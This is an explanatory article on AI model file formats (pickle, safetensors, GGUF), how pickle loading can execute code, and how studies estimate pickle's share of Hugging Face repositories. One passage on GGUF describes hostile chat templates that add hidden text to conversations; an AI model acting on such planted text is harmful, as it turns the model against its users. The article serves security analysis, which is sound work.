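# How common pickle and other unsafe file formats are on AI model hubs

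## What are pickle, safetensors and GGUF files?

Pickle, safetensors and GGUF are file formats for storing and sharing trained AI models. Pickle, the oldest, comes from the programming language Python and can save nearly any kind of data. Safetensors and GGUF are newer and were made only for models. Loading a safetensors or GGUF file reads numbers and text into memory, whereas loading a pickle file runs a short program written by whoever made the file, which is a security risk. People load strangers' models every day, so researchers and security companies have tried to count how many publicly shared models are still pickle files, and their results differ widely.

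### Hubs and repositories

A model hub is a website where people publish trained models for others to download, much as programmers publish source code on GitHub. The largest belongs to the company Hugging Face, whose *Hub documentation* lists over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million small applications. A security scan described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) covered every public model repository on 26 November 2026, a total of 3,273,389. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported over 1.8 million. If few of those have since disappeared, roughly 45% of the repositories now on the hub are newer than that paper, and percentages measured before then do not include them.

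A repository is one model's folder on the hub. It uses Git, a version-control system, so it keeps a history of changes. Its owner can put any file in it, including the weights, a settings file, documentation (which Hugging Face calls a model card) and leftovers from training. Kellas and colleagues note that owners who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle copy for older software, so a repository may hold the same weights in both formats. A format's share of a hub can therefore differ considerably depending on whether one counts files or repositories.

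### What people save when they save a model

Training a neural network produces numbers called weights, which programs store in named arrays called tensors. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) lists the contents of a toy image classifier, which has ten tensors with names such as `conv1.weight` and 62,006 numbers in total. A large language model has billions of numbers arranged in a similar way. PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, calls this table of names and tensors a *state dict*, and Inkawhich recommends saving only the state dict.

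To run a model from a state dict, a user also needs the model's architecture, meaning the code that determines which tensor multiplies what and in which order. That code is normally in a library on the user's own computer. PyTorch can also save the entire model object with one line of code, but pickle then stores a path to the definition of the model's class instead of the class itself, so the file may stop working if someone reorganises the project.

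People who want to pause training and resume it later also save the internal numbers of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the count of passes through the data, and the latest error. Inkawhich estimates that such a checkpoint is two to three times the size of the model alone.

Sharing a finished model, then, requires names, shapes and numbers, plus code that the recipient usually already has. None of this requires a file format that can run programs. Model files gained that ability largely because PyTorch uses pickle, Python's existing general-purpose tool for saving objects.

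### How loading a pickle file works

Python's *pickle* module converts a Python object into a string of bytes and back. It has to handle user-defined classes as well as built-in types such as numbers and lists, so a pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Python loads the file by running these instructions in a small interpreter.

According to a comment in Python's source code, this interpreter performs each instruction once, from first to last, and has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It keeps objects on a stack, a pile where instructions add or remove items at the top, and uses a numbered list, the memo, for objects that come up again later. When it reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the object on top of the stack.

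Most of the instructions in a pickle file are harmless, such as those that push the number 1 or a piece of text onto the stack, or gather the top few items into a list. The danger comes from GLOBAL and REDUCE. GLOBAL is followed by the name of a Python module and the name of something inside it; the interpreter imports the module and puts that function or class on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. Later versions of the format added variants of these instructions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a scanner for pickled models, lists five instructions that import things and six that call or construct them.

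Both abilities have honest uses. The oldest version of the format has no instruction for raw bytes, so when Python saves the three bytes `abc` in that version, it writes down a way to make them. Leaving out the memo, loading goes like this:

| Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `_codecs encode` | imports the module `_codecs` and fetches its function `encode` | `encode` |
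| MARK | puts down a marker | `encode`, marker |
| UNICODE `abc` | pushes a piece of text | `encode`, marker, "abc" |
| UNICODE `latin1` | pushes another piece of text | `encode`, marker, "abc", "latin1" |
| TUPLE | bundles everything above the marker | `encode`, ("abc", "latin1") |
| REDUCE | calls `encode` with the bundle as its arguments | the bytes `abc` |
| STOP | returns the top object | empty |

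So a Python function ran while the file was loading. This function, `encode`, harmlessly turns text into bytes, and the load would fail without it. But the interpreter never checked that it was `encode`. By default, Python imports any function or class named in the data. Normally, the function is set by the object's class, which has a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and its arguments for pickle to write down. An attacker can make a file that names a different function.

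The file holds only the function's name, not its code, but this gives little protection because any ordinary Python installation already contains functions that delete files and start other programs. The call happens while the model is loading, so testing the model afterwards is too late to prevent it.

Python's developers have long known that unpickling data from untrusted sources is risky. Early versions of Python checked whether a function was marked as safe for unpickling. The developers removed those checks in version 2.3, released in 2003. A comment in the source code explains that nobody had done the security analysis needed to justify trusting pickles from strangers, and that the developers saw no use that justified the effort. The pickle module's documentation now opens with the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

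Whether a pickle file can run code depends on the loader. A program can list the file's instructions without carrying them out, as Python's *pickletools* module does, so a hub can inspect pickles safely. A program can also use a restricted interpreter. PyTorch's weights-only loader permits only basic types and the functions and classes that a plain state dict requires, and stops with an error at anything else. This greatly reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the loader doesn't protect against files that tie up the machine, and memory corruption remains possible. Some software also turns off the restrictions. Kellas and colleagues give the example of flair, a text-processing library whose models use functions and classes outside the permitted list.

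### Model files that contain pickle

Many pickle files on model hubs have names that don't identify them as pickle. PyTorch's save function uses pickle by default, and by convention users give the saved files a `.pt` or `.pth` extension. On Hugging Face, a PyTorch weights file is often named `pytorch_model.bin`, which is also a pickled file, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains.

The pickle is only a small part of such a file. Since version 1.6, PyTorch has saved files as ZIP archives by default. Inside the archive, a folder called `data` holds the raw numbers, with one file per block. Beside it are small entries for the byte order and a version number, and the pickle itself, `data.pkl`, which contains the instructions for assembling the blocks into named tensors. In a model of several gigabytes, nearly all the bytes are inert numbers, as in a safetensors file. But the loader still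 has to interpret `data.pkl` to find out which block belongs to which tensor, and one short instruction in it is enough to call a function.

Users of scikit-learn, a Python library for decision trees, regressions and other mostly non-neural methods, often save models as `.joblib` files, which also contain pickle. The joblib library extends Python's pickler to handle large arrays efficiently. It normally saves the entire model object, including references to its classes, whereas PyTorch users more often save a table of tensors.

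Qin and colleagues have a definition that covers all these cases. A pickle-based model, for them, is a file whose loading requires the interpretation of at least one pickle stream, whether the stream stands alone or inside a ZIP, GZ or TAR wrapper. The definition goes by what the loader does and ignores the file's name. That makes it the right one in principle and an expensive one to apply to millions of files. (Some other formats, ONNX, NumPy and HDF5 among them, are a matter of dispute.)

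### A safetensors file, byte by byte

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. The format stores only the tensor names, shapes and numbers needed to share a model. Qin and colleagues class it as "data-based", unlike "code-based" formats such as pickle, because the file follows a fixed schema and contains no instructions to execute.

*Crate safetensors* on docs.rs, the documentation for the format's Rust library, describes the layout of a safetensors file. The first eight bytes are a whole number, stored lowest byte first, that gives the length of the header. The header follows, written in JSON (a common notation for structured data), and must begin with an opening curly bracket. For each tensor, it lists a name, a number type, a shape, and two offsets that mark where the tensor's bytes begin and end. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers.

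A post on the programmers' site Zenn shows part of the header of a real model. The header is 30,368 bytes long, or 76A0 in hexadecimal, so the file opens with the bytes A0 and 76, followed by six zero bytes. The first tensor is `model.embed_tokens.weight`, with type F32, shape 49,152 by 576, and offsets 0 and 113,246,208. F32 uses four bytes per number, so the tensor takes up 49,152 × 576 × 4 = 113,246,208 bytes, which matches the offsets. Offsets count from the end of the header, so the tensor starts 30,376 bytes into the file, after the eight-byte length and the header. A program that needs only this tensor can read it directly from that point.

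The safetensors format has no field for functions, classes or other Python objects. Its header has one free-form section for notes, which accepts only text labels with text values. To store a scikit-learn decision tree in safetensors, a developer would have to break it up into arrays and write code to reassemble it.

The loader also checks for malformed files. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, it rejects any file with a header of more than 100 MB, because parsing a header that large could exhaust the computer's memory. It also rejects a file whose tensors do not exactly fill the space after the header, so nobody can add extra data at the end.

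A well-designed file format can still have bugs in the code that loads it, so it is useful to have outsiders examine that code. The security firm Trail of Bits audited safetensors in 2023, in what Hugging Face describes as a joint initiative with two other AI organisations, EleutherAI and Stability AI. Kellas and colleagues write that the format is considered secure after independent audits. Hugging Face contributed the project to the Linux Foundation, which has owned it since March 2026.

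### GGUF

GGUF appeared in August 2023. Most of its users run language models on their own computers with llama.cpp, LM Studio and similar programs, and want a single file to download. Along with the weights, a GGUF file contains the settings and vocabulary, which a safetensors model usually keeps in several small text files.

According to Düzgün, a GGUF file starts with a header and a table of metadata, followed by a table of the tensors, padding up to an alignment boundary, and then the weights. The metadata are named values, such as the model's architecture and the vocabulary it uses to split text into pieces. To load the weights, a program reads only the byte ranges that the tables specify. It therefore skips any extra bytes after the last tensor without warning, whereas the safetensors loader would stop with an error.

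One of the metadata entries in GGUF, the chat template, is still a program. A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single stretch of text, with markers to show whose turn it is, and different models expect different markers. The template, stored under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`, is a small script in the templating language Jinja that builds this text before every reply. It can have loops and conditions, which pickle lacks. Programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, run the template in a restricted engine without Python, where the usual tricks for reaching the operating system from a template fail.

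A hostile template can still add text to the conversation that the user never sees, and Düzgün found some on Hugging Face that do. A person or an AI agent has to act on that text for it to do damage, whereas a hostile pickle can do damage as soon as an unrestricted loader opens it. Models in safetensors and PyTorch form carry the same kind of template in a separate text file, usually `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`.

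## Which formats count as unsafe, and how does a scan recognise them?

The share of models reported as "unsafe" depends on which formats count as unsafe and how the scan identifies a file's format. Researchers agree that pickle counts as unsafe and safetensors does not. They disagree about most other formats, including ONNX (a format for moving models between libraries), HDF5 (a container for scientific data in which the library Keras long saved its models), NumPy's array files, and SavedModel (the native format of Google's library TensorFlow).

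### What different researchers call unsafe

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) use the broadest definition of an unsafe format. They count ONNX, NumPy, HDF5 and every other format except safetensors as unsafe. They also built example attacks to show how someone could plant code in a model.

Their attack on ONNX is weak support for this. An attacker can write Python code in an ONNX file's text metadata, but opening the file only reads the code as text. The attack works only if the victim's own program then executes that text, which an ordinary program has no reason to do. The same attack would work on safetensors, whose header also has room for free-form text, so it gives no reason to classify one format as safe and the other as unsafe.

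The case for counting NumPy files as unsafe is stronger. A NumPy array can hold Python objects instead of plain numbers, and NumPy saves those objects with pickle. A `.npy` file may therefore contain pickle, but current versions of NumPy refuse to load such an array unless the user sets `allow_pickle=True`, so a user who keeps the default is safe from it. A percentage that follows this definition is best read as the share of files that are not safetensors, which is larger than the share that can run code when loaded.

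Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, drew finer distinctions. Their paper describes MalHug, a scanner that they ran on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial company Ant Group, and it sorts 15 formats into three groups:

- Vulnerable: pickle, its close relatives joblib, dill and cloudpickle, and marshal, Python's format for compiled code.
- Partly vulnerable: HDF5 and three TensorFlow formats (SavedModel, Checkpoint and TFLite).
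- Not vulnerable, as far as anyone knew in 2024: safetensors, GGUF, ONNX, NumPy, JSON and MsgPack.

They rank formats by how much each one lets its author express. Pickle ranks highest because it can create almost any Python object. Keras models can include a Lambda layer, which runs Python code written by the model's author, and an HDF5 file stores that code in compiled form. TensorFlow models can use custom operators, but the user has to load those explicitly, which makes an attack harder.

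However, it is hard to see why the middle group includes both Lambda layers and TensorFlow checkpoints. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that code in a Lambda layer runs at load time if nothing blocks it. For a victim with an unprotected loader, that is as bad as pickle. They say a TensorFlow checkpoint stores only weight values.

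SavedModel is a borderline case. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) consider it inherently safer than pickle because it cannot directly run arbitrary Python. But it stores a complete TensorFlow program, and they note that TensorFlow's security documentation describes models as programs. Some TensorFlow operations read and write files, so a model that includes them can do harm when someone uses it, even if loading it did no harm.

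GGUF may also be harder to classify than it first appears. Zhao and colleagues call it secure because it is limited to predefined computations, but many GGUF files contain a chat template, which is a script. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (2026) extends the concern about pickle to any format that mixes data with executable logic, and gives Lambda layers as its example. Taken literally, that principle would make GGUF unsafe too. Whether it should count as unsafe depends on how tightly the program that runs the template restricts what it can do.

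Kellas and colleagues avoid most of these borderline cases by counting only the pickle family. They give three reasons: pickle is popular, it is the most expressive format and so the hardest to secure, and almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face use it. They acknowledge that other formats, such as HDF5 and TorchScript (a PyTorch format for compiled models), can also run code. They say that some SavedModel and ONNX operations can be abused, but that nobody had observed a real attack.

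Known attacks give more reason to leave out SavedModel and ONNX than to leave out HDF5. Of the 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found, 76 used pickle variants and the other 15 used Keras Lambda layers. A pickle count therefore misses some files in formats that attackers have used. The count by Kellas and colleagues is still fair, because they present it only as a count of pickle.

### The same file under different loaders

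Digregorio and colleagues object to judging formats. They examined five popular libraries (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and rated each way of saving or loading a model, so one format can get several ratings. A PyTorch pickle is insecure if the user turns off the weights-only loader, but otherwise belongs with the security-minded options. An HDF5 file is insecure when it holds a whole Keras model, but much less risky when it holds only weights.

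They also found that a harmless-looking format can have a dangerous loader. Keras's newer `.keras` files and the `.skops` files that some scikit-learn users use instead of pickle both describe the model in JSON. The two loaders had six previously unknown flaws, and each flaw let a specially made file run code. Keras's developers have fixed the three flaws in their library, but Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat Keras's "safe mode" as a security boundary.

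The objection is sound, but a hub scan cannot do much to address it, because the file doesn't show which library version or settings the next person will use. The best approach available is to count files that would run code under an unrestricted loader and state that assumption.

The table shows the classifications side by side. Its last column comes from a comparison in the safetensors documentation on docs.rs, whose author calls it a personal and probably biased view.

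| Format | Zhao and colleagues | Kellas and colleagues | Digregorio and colleagues | docs.rs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | vulnerable | pickle | can run code unless the loader is restricted | unsafe |
| HDF5 | partly vulnerable | other | can run code if it holds a whole model | safe |
| SavedModel | partly vulnerable | other | can run code | safe |
| TensorFlow checkpoint | partly vulnerable | other | weights only | not rated |
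| ONNX | not vulnerable | other | limited to a fixed set of operations | safe |
| NumPy | not vulnerable | other | not rated | safe |
| GGUF | not vulnerable | its own category | not rated | not rated |
| Safetensors | not vulnerable | its own category | not rated | safe |

Although the developers of safetensors wanted to replace pickle, they judged rival formats less harshly than most outside researchers did. They counted a format as safe if a person could open a randomly downloaded file and expect it not to run arbitrary code. They marked HDF5 safe while noting that its software had a history of memory bugs, which they considered far less serious than pickle's code execution risk.

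### Recognising a format by the file's name

The fastest way to identify a file's format is to check its extension. Hugging Face lists the file names in each repository, so a scanner can classify millions of files without downloading any weights.

Kellas and colleagues classified files by extension. They counted a file as pickle if its name ended in `.pkl`, `.pickle`, `.joblib`, `.dill`, `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`. Safetensors and GGUF files have their own extensions. The researchers grouped many others, including `.h5`, `.ckpt`, `.onnx`, `.npy`, `.keras` and `.nemo`, in a category called "other". They acknowledge that an extension is only a proxy for what the file contains.

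The extension `.bin` is the least informative because it stands for "binary", which describes nearly every model file. On Hugging Face it usually means PyTorch weights. But OpenVINO (Intel's software for running models) and CTranslate2 (a program for running translation and speech models quickly) also store weights in `.bin` files, without using pickle. Counting by extension misclassifies those files as pickle.

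The studies disagree on how to classify `.ckpt` (short for "checkpoint") files. *Paws in the Pickle Jar* (2023), a survey of Hugging Face by the security and data company Splunk, describes them as TensorFlow checkpoints. Zhao and colleagues also put them under TensorFlow, Kellas and colleagues put them under "other", and Qin and colleagues list them with PyTorch as possible pickles.

Qin and colleagues probably have the better guess. TensorFlow has long split a checkpoint into several files with names such as `model.ckpt.index`, which do not end in `.ckpt`. PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library, does use that ending for its pickled checkpoints, and the image generator Stable Diffusion first came out as a PyTorch `.ckpt` file. Counts that assign the extension to TensorFlow are therefore likely to miss some pickles.

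Scans miss other pickle files because their extensions are not on the list of pickle formats. Files for NeMo, Nvidia's library for speech and language models, are archives that can contain a pickled checkpoint, but Kellas and colleagues classify `.nemo` as "other". PaddlePaddle, a library from the Chinese company Baidu, saves weights as `.pdparams` files, which also use pickle. The safetensors documentation marks that format as unsafe, but none of the four studies' lists includes the extension.

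Counting files by extension can overstate how many models are stored as pickle, even when the extension identifies the format correctly. For example, Hugging Face's training software writes a file called `training_args.bin`, which records settings such as the learning rate and batch size. The file is a pickle and could be dangerous, so a security scanner should check it, but it contains no model weights. A count of models stored as pickle should therefore exclude it, which a rule that looks only for `.bin` can't do.

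Qin and colleagues offer the best check so far on how large these errors are, using popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They began with 10,125 files that had any of 13 suspicious extensions. They accepted 8,859 of these as pickle because Hugging Face's own pickle scanner had returned a valid result for them.

That left 1,266 files to test. The team tried to load the PyTorch files inside an isolated container, opened the NumPy files in a mode that refuses pickle, and looked inside the NeMo archives for a pickled checkpoint. They found 685 pickles and 580 files that did not need pickle, and could not classify the last one. In total, 9,544 of the 10,125 suspect files (94%) were pickle.

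So the extensions were mostly right, at least in this sample. The figure would differ for a list without NumPy or ZIP files, or for older repositories. It also leaves out any pickles without suspicious names, because the researchers looked only at files with suspicious ones.

### Recognising a format by its first bytes

A scanner can also read the beginning of the file. Many formats start with a fixed sequence of bytes, so a program can identify the format even if someone has renamed the file. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli's program tried a series of such rules in order, the third of which tested for the layout of a safetensors header.

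Here is how the main formats begin, with byte values in hexadecimal:

| Format | Beginning of the file |
|---|---|
| Pickle, version 2 or later | byte 80, then the version number |
| Pickle, versions 0 and 1 | no marker, just the first instruction |
| PyTorch since version 1.6 | `PK`, as in other ZIP archives |
| HDF5 | byte 89, then `HDF` |
| NumPy array | byte 93, then `NUMPY` |
| GGUF | `GGUF` |
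| Safetensors | eight bytes for the header's length, then `{` |
| ONNX | no fixed marker, but usually byte 08 |

Most PyTorch models are ZIP archives, which begin with `PK` instead of the pickle marker, so a scanner that looks only for the marker will miss them and count far too few pickles. Keras's `.keras` files, `.skops` files and NumPy's multi-array `.npz` files are also ZIP archives, so a scanner that treats every ZIP archive as a PyTorch model will count too many. The scanner has to read the archive's table of contents and look for `data.pkl`.

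Pickles in the oldest version of the format have no marker. They begin directly with their first instruction, which may be the letter `c`, the code for GLOBAL. Many ordinary text files also begin with that letter.

Joblib files cause a different problem because users can compress them when saving. According to Joblib's *Serialization and memory-mapped loading*, the default compression method is zlib, and users can also choose gzip, bz2, lzma, xz or lz4. A compressed file starts with the compressor's marker, which for zlib is normally the letter `x`, and the pickle marker appears only after decompression. A scanner that checks only the first byte will miss the file, even though its `.joblib` extension would identify it.

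The order of the rules matters because some markers overlap. The first byte of a safetensors file depends on the length of its header and can be 0x80, the same as the pickle marker, as it is when the header is 30,336 bytes long.

A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, and the safetensors library pads headers to a multiple of eight bytes, so the file's first byte has only 32 possible values. One of these is the byte that marks a pickle. If header lengths are spread evenly, a program that tests for that single byte before testing for safetensors would report about 3% of safetensors files as pickle. Checking the second byte as well removes nearly all of these mistakes, because in a real pickle it has to be a small version number.

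A file's first bytes can also identify it as HDF5, but they don't show whether it contains a Lambda layer. To find these layers, Zhao and colleagues had to extract the model description from each Keras file and check it layer by layer. In July 2024 they counted 17,739 Keras models on Hugging Face by extension and found only 72 instances of Lambda layers, so well over 99% of the models had none. Calling the whole format unsafe is still defensible, since an attacker could add such a layer.

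### One repository, counted three ways

Suppose someone publishes a model that predicts house prices from a written description and a few measurements. The repository has five files. Two hold the same weights, one as a PyTorch pickle and the other as safetensors. The third is an ONNX version of the model, and the fourth contains the training settings. The fifth is a scikit-learn object, saved with joblib, that puts the measurements on a common scale before they are passed to the model.

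Splunk searched for a list of file types that included `pytorch_model.bin` and `.onnx` but not `.joblib` or `.safetensors`. The table classifies the five files by that list, by the mapping from Kellas and colleagues, and by the rule that everything except safetensors is unsafe.

| File | Splunk's list | Kellas and colleagues | Everything but safetensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pytorch_model.bin` | pickle | pickle | unsafe |
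| `training_args.bin` | not listed | pickle | unsafe |
| `model.safetensors` | not listed | safetensors | safe |
| `model.onnx` | ONNX | other | unsafe |
| `scaler.joblib` | not listed | pickle | unsafe |
| Share | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Each count is correct for the list it uses. Splunk's list leaves out the safetensors file, which raises the pickle share, but it also leaves out two pickles, which lowers the share by more in this repository, so its result is the lowest. On a hub where many repositories had moved to safetensors and had few leftover files, the same list would exaggerate the share of pickle.

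Splunk's search may be less strict than its list. After selecting repositories that contain one of the listed files, it sorts their files with a second pattern that accepts any name ending in `.bin`. If that pattern matches `training_args.bin`, the result becomes 2 of 3, or 67%.

The share falls to 33% if we count only the three files that contain the price model, since one of them is pickle. A crude scanner that checked only the first byte for the pickle marker would miss both PyTorch files, because they are ZIP archives. It would find only `scaler.joblib` and report a share of 20%. If the owner had compressed `scaler.joblib`, the scanner would find no pickle.

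Kellas and colleagues count repositories rather than files, so they would count this as one repository with both pickle and safetensors. If the owner deleted `pytorch_model.bin`, nobody could download the price model as a pickle any more, but the repository would stay in the same category because `training_args.bin` and `scaler.joblib` would still be there.

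## What have scans of whole hubs found?

Splunk counted file formats across Hugging Face in March 2023, and Zhao and colleagues did so again in July 2024. Both presented their headline figures for pickle, 83.5% and 55%, as shares of models, but neither figure measures that. Pickle's share by repository was about 60% in 2023 and about 50% in 2024. The hub has more than quadrupled since then, and newer figures on its formats are few and partly contradictory.

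### Splunk's count of March 2023

Splunk used data from Hugging Face's API (its interface for programs) about each repository, including its file names. It searched for repositories with a file name that matched any of ten patterns: `.pkl`, `.pickle`, `.pt`, `pytorch_model.bin`, `.ckpt`, `.h5`, `.pb`, `.onnx`, `.yaml` and `.yml`. It then grouped the files by extension and counted them.

| Extension | Files | Share of the total |
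|---|---|---|
| `.pt`, `.bin` | 218,886 | 74.1% |
| `.pkl`, `.pickle` | 29,289 | 9.9% |
| `.onnx` | 18,091 | 6.1% |
| `.yaml`, `.yml` | 11,805 | 4.0% |
| `.ckpt` | 8,275 | 2.8% |
| `.h5` | 6,840 | 2.3% |
| `.pb` | 2,224 | 0.8% |
| Total | 295,410 | 100% |

Splunk combined the PyTorch and pickle rows and reported that they made up 83.5% of all models. The two rows add up to 248,175 files, or 84.0%. The search also had a label for files it could not classify, but the published table has no row for that label. About 1,800 files with that label would explain the half-point difference.

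The choice of patterns matters much more because it leaves out safetensors, so people could have uploaded any number of safetensors files without changing the result. If those files had been counted, about 15,000 of them would have lowered the share to 80%, and about 201,000 would have lowered it to half. Safetensors was only six months old at the time, so the omission probably mattered less than it would today, but we can't tell from Splunk's table how much it mattered.

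Other choices lowered the figure. YAML files usually hold settings, and excluding them raises the share to 87.5%. Counting `.ckpt` files as pickle too, which is probably more accurate, raises it to 90.4%. The patterns also missed pickles named `.pth` or `.joblib`.

Splunk also found PyTorch or pickle files in 89,354 repositories, which belonged to 19,459 authors. Hugging Face then had about 148,000 public models and datasets, so roughly 60% of them contained pickle. This is lower than the 84% from the file count mainly because it includes repositories that had none of the listed file types.

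Even the 60% figure is rough, because Splunk gave only a combined total for models and datasets. If 20,000 of the 148,000 repositories were datasets without model files, about 70% of the model repositories would contain pickle. Some model repositories are empty, and excluding them would raise the share further.

The larger number has stayed in use longer. *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026), a paper on inconsistencies between Python's own pickle readers, quotes an estimate that 80% of openly shared models were pickle-based in 2023. The estimate is probably Splunk's. The paper dates it correctly, but Splunk measured a share of selected files rather than of all openly shared models.

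### Zhao and colleagues' count of July 2024

On 12 July 2024, Zhao and colleagues collected metadata for 760,999 models on Hugging Face. They dropped those with restricted access and kept 705,991 repositories for their malware scan. Of these, 133,058 contained only a README and a small Git settings file, which left 572,933 with other content.

They classified the models by file extension, using a broader list of extensions than Splunk's. PyTorch files (`.pt`, `.pth` and `.bin`) accounted for 335,893 models, or 51.0%. Other pickle files (`.pkl`, `.pickle`, `.joblib` and `.dill`) accounted for 26,696, or 4.1%. Keras and TensorFlow files together accounted for 34,134. Adding the two pickle groups, they concluded that over 55% of models used pickle.

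Zhao and colleagues count a repository once for each format it contains. A mixed repository, which holds both pickle and safetensors files, therefore adds one entry to the pickle total and one to the safetensors total. The 55% is a share of these entries. This is why the percentages don't fit either number of repositories. If 335,893 is 51.0% of the total, the total is about 658,600, which is more than the number of non-empty repositories but less than the number of all repositories.

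The paper's totals put the number of repositories containing pickle, judged by file extension, between 335,893 and 362,589. Some repositories with a `.pkl` or `.joblib` file probably also have a PyTorch file, but the totals don't show how many. The lower figure assumes all of them do, and the higher figure assumes none do.

| Pickle as a share of | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format entries | about 658,600 | 55% |
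| All accessible repositories | 705,991 | 48% to 51% |
| Non-empty repositories | 572,933 | 59% to 63% |

The last row is the most useful for estimating how many downloadable models are stored as pickle, because it excludes empty repositories. It is still somewhat too high, because some `.bin` files are not pickled models.

Subtracting PyTorch, other pickles, Keras and TensorFlow leaves about 262,000 entries for all other formats, including safetensors, GGUF and ONNX. So in July 2024, safetensors was in at most 37% of accessible repositories, or 46% of non-empty ones. Pickle was still more common than safetensors across the hub as a whole, nearly two years after safetensors came out.

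### Where the range of 41% to 55% comes from

Readers looking for a single estimate of pickle's share will probably find the range 41% to 55%, which comes from Kellas and colleagues. They found pickle in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and wrote that this agreed with earlier estimates, citing two papers for the range. The upper end is pickle's share of format entries in Zhao and colleagues' paper.

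The lower end of the range should come from *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024). On 18 March 2024 they retrieved metadata for all 555,755 model repositories then on Hugging Face and cloned the 4,023 with the most downloads, which contained 22,834 model files. They identified each file's format from its bytes and found that 9,368 (41.0%) were safetensors. They called the other 13,466 (59%) unsafe.

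The 41% is the share of safetensors, which Kellas and colleagues very probably mistook for the share of pickle. The pickle share isn't 59% either, because that figure includes NumPy and ONNX files under Casey and colleagues' broad definition.

Two tables in their paper contain enough information to work out the pickle share. One gives the results of trying to plant code in files of five types, and the other lists the unsafe files that Hugging Face's scanner failed to flag. The scanner ignores NumPy and HDF5 files, so the second table should include all the unsafe ones. Together, the tables account for exactly 13,466 unsafe files, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

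| Format | Files | Share of 22,834 |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | 9,368 | 41.0% |
| PyTorch (`torch.save`) | 8,058 | 35.3% |
| NumPy | 2,357 | 10.3% |
| ONNX | 1,919 | 8.4% |
| HDF5 | 581 | 2.5% |
| Plain pickle | 539 | 2.4% |
| Joblib | 7 | under 0.1% |
| TorchScript | 5 | under 0.1% |

PyTorch, plain pickle and joblib add up to 8,604 files, or 38%. In this sample, safetensors files slightly outnumbered pickles. GGUF files are absent because the researchers did not search for the `.gguf` extension.

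The corrected range of 38% to 55% differs little from the original and still includes 44.9%. This agreement is almost a coincidence, though, because the studies counted different things. Casey and colleagues counted files in popular repositories, Zhao and colleagues counted format entries across the hub, and Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories.

Casey and colleagues' result also doesn't describe the whole hub, because they sampled only the most downloaded repositories. They write that 59% of models on Hugging Face are in unsafe formats, with a margin of error of 2% at 98% confidence, but that margin assumes a random sample. Their sample leaves out the half a million repositories with fewer downloads, whose owners may have had less reason to add a safetensors copy.

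### How many models use safetensors now?

Hugging Face has grown so fast that Zhao and colleagues' July 2024 count of pickle covers only a minority of its repositories. In November 2026, Düzgün scanned more than four times as many repositories as they had listed, but the scan was for malicious GGUF models, so it can't replace the earlier count.

Studies from 2025 give two very different figures for the use of safetensors. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) has the higher one, mentioning in its background section that over 700,000 models on Hugging Face used the format. That would be around 38% of the about 1.86 million models on the hub in July 2025.

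*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which of those 1.86 million models were built from which others. Its appendix puts safetensors at 6.6% of models released with weights. That would be only about 123,000 models even if all 1.86 million had weights.

The lower figure, 6.6%, is hard to believe. Laufer and colleagues cite a Hugging Face search page, filtered by library, that they visited on 21 July 2025. Their data list each model's main library separately from its tags, and the two can differ. For example, a model made with Hugging Face's Transformers library may have Transformers as its main library and safetensors only among its tags. If the 6.6% includes only models whose main library is "safetensors", it would miss most models that use the format. This is a guess, but it would explain a gap of this size.

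Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* calls safetensors the default format on the hub and says that "tens of thousands of models" use it. That is fewer than even the 6.6% figure suggests, so the phrase is best read loosely. The 700,000 figure is the most plausible of the three, although it is mentioned only in passing, with no explanation of how it was counted.

A better count would be easy to make. *Sort models by parameter count*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, gives an API request that returns every model with the safetensors tag. A table of metadata on Hugging Face lists the tags of 1.86 million models up to 12 July 2025, so anyone can download it and count the models with that tag as of that date.

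Pickle is harder to count because Hugging Face has no search filter for it, as it does for Safetensors, GGUF and ONNX. The closest is the filter for PyTorch, a library whose models may be stored in safetensors instead. That filter can also miss pickles made with other libraries, such as scikit-learn. A reliable count has to start from the list of files in each repository.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected such lists on an impressive scale. On 28 February 2026 they found 2,669,500 distinct public repositories on Hugging Face and requested the file list of each. They wanted to know what makes a model popular, however, so they removed most of the hub before analysing it:

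- Leaving out repositories less than six months old brought the number down to 1,935,844.
- Leaving out those smaller than 300 MiB (about 315 million bytes) halved it to 967,002.
- Leaving out those with fewer than two likes reduced it to 66,909, or 2.5% of the original list.

Among the remaining models, the most downloaded tenth used safetensors more often than the bottom 80%. The association was weak, at 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure can't be converted into a share for the whole hub, partly because the size limit excludes nearly all small scikit-learn models, which people often save as pickle.

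The latest of these counts to cover pickle across the whole hub is from July 2024. None of these studies gives a 2026 figure for the share of all repositories that contain pickle, or for the share that offer their weights only as pickle. The share of repositories with safetensors isn't enough to calculate either figure, because some repositories have both formats and others have neither.

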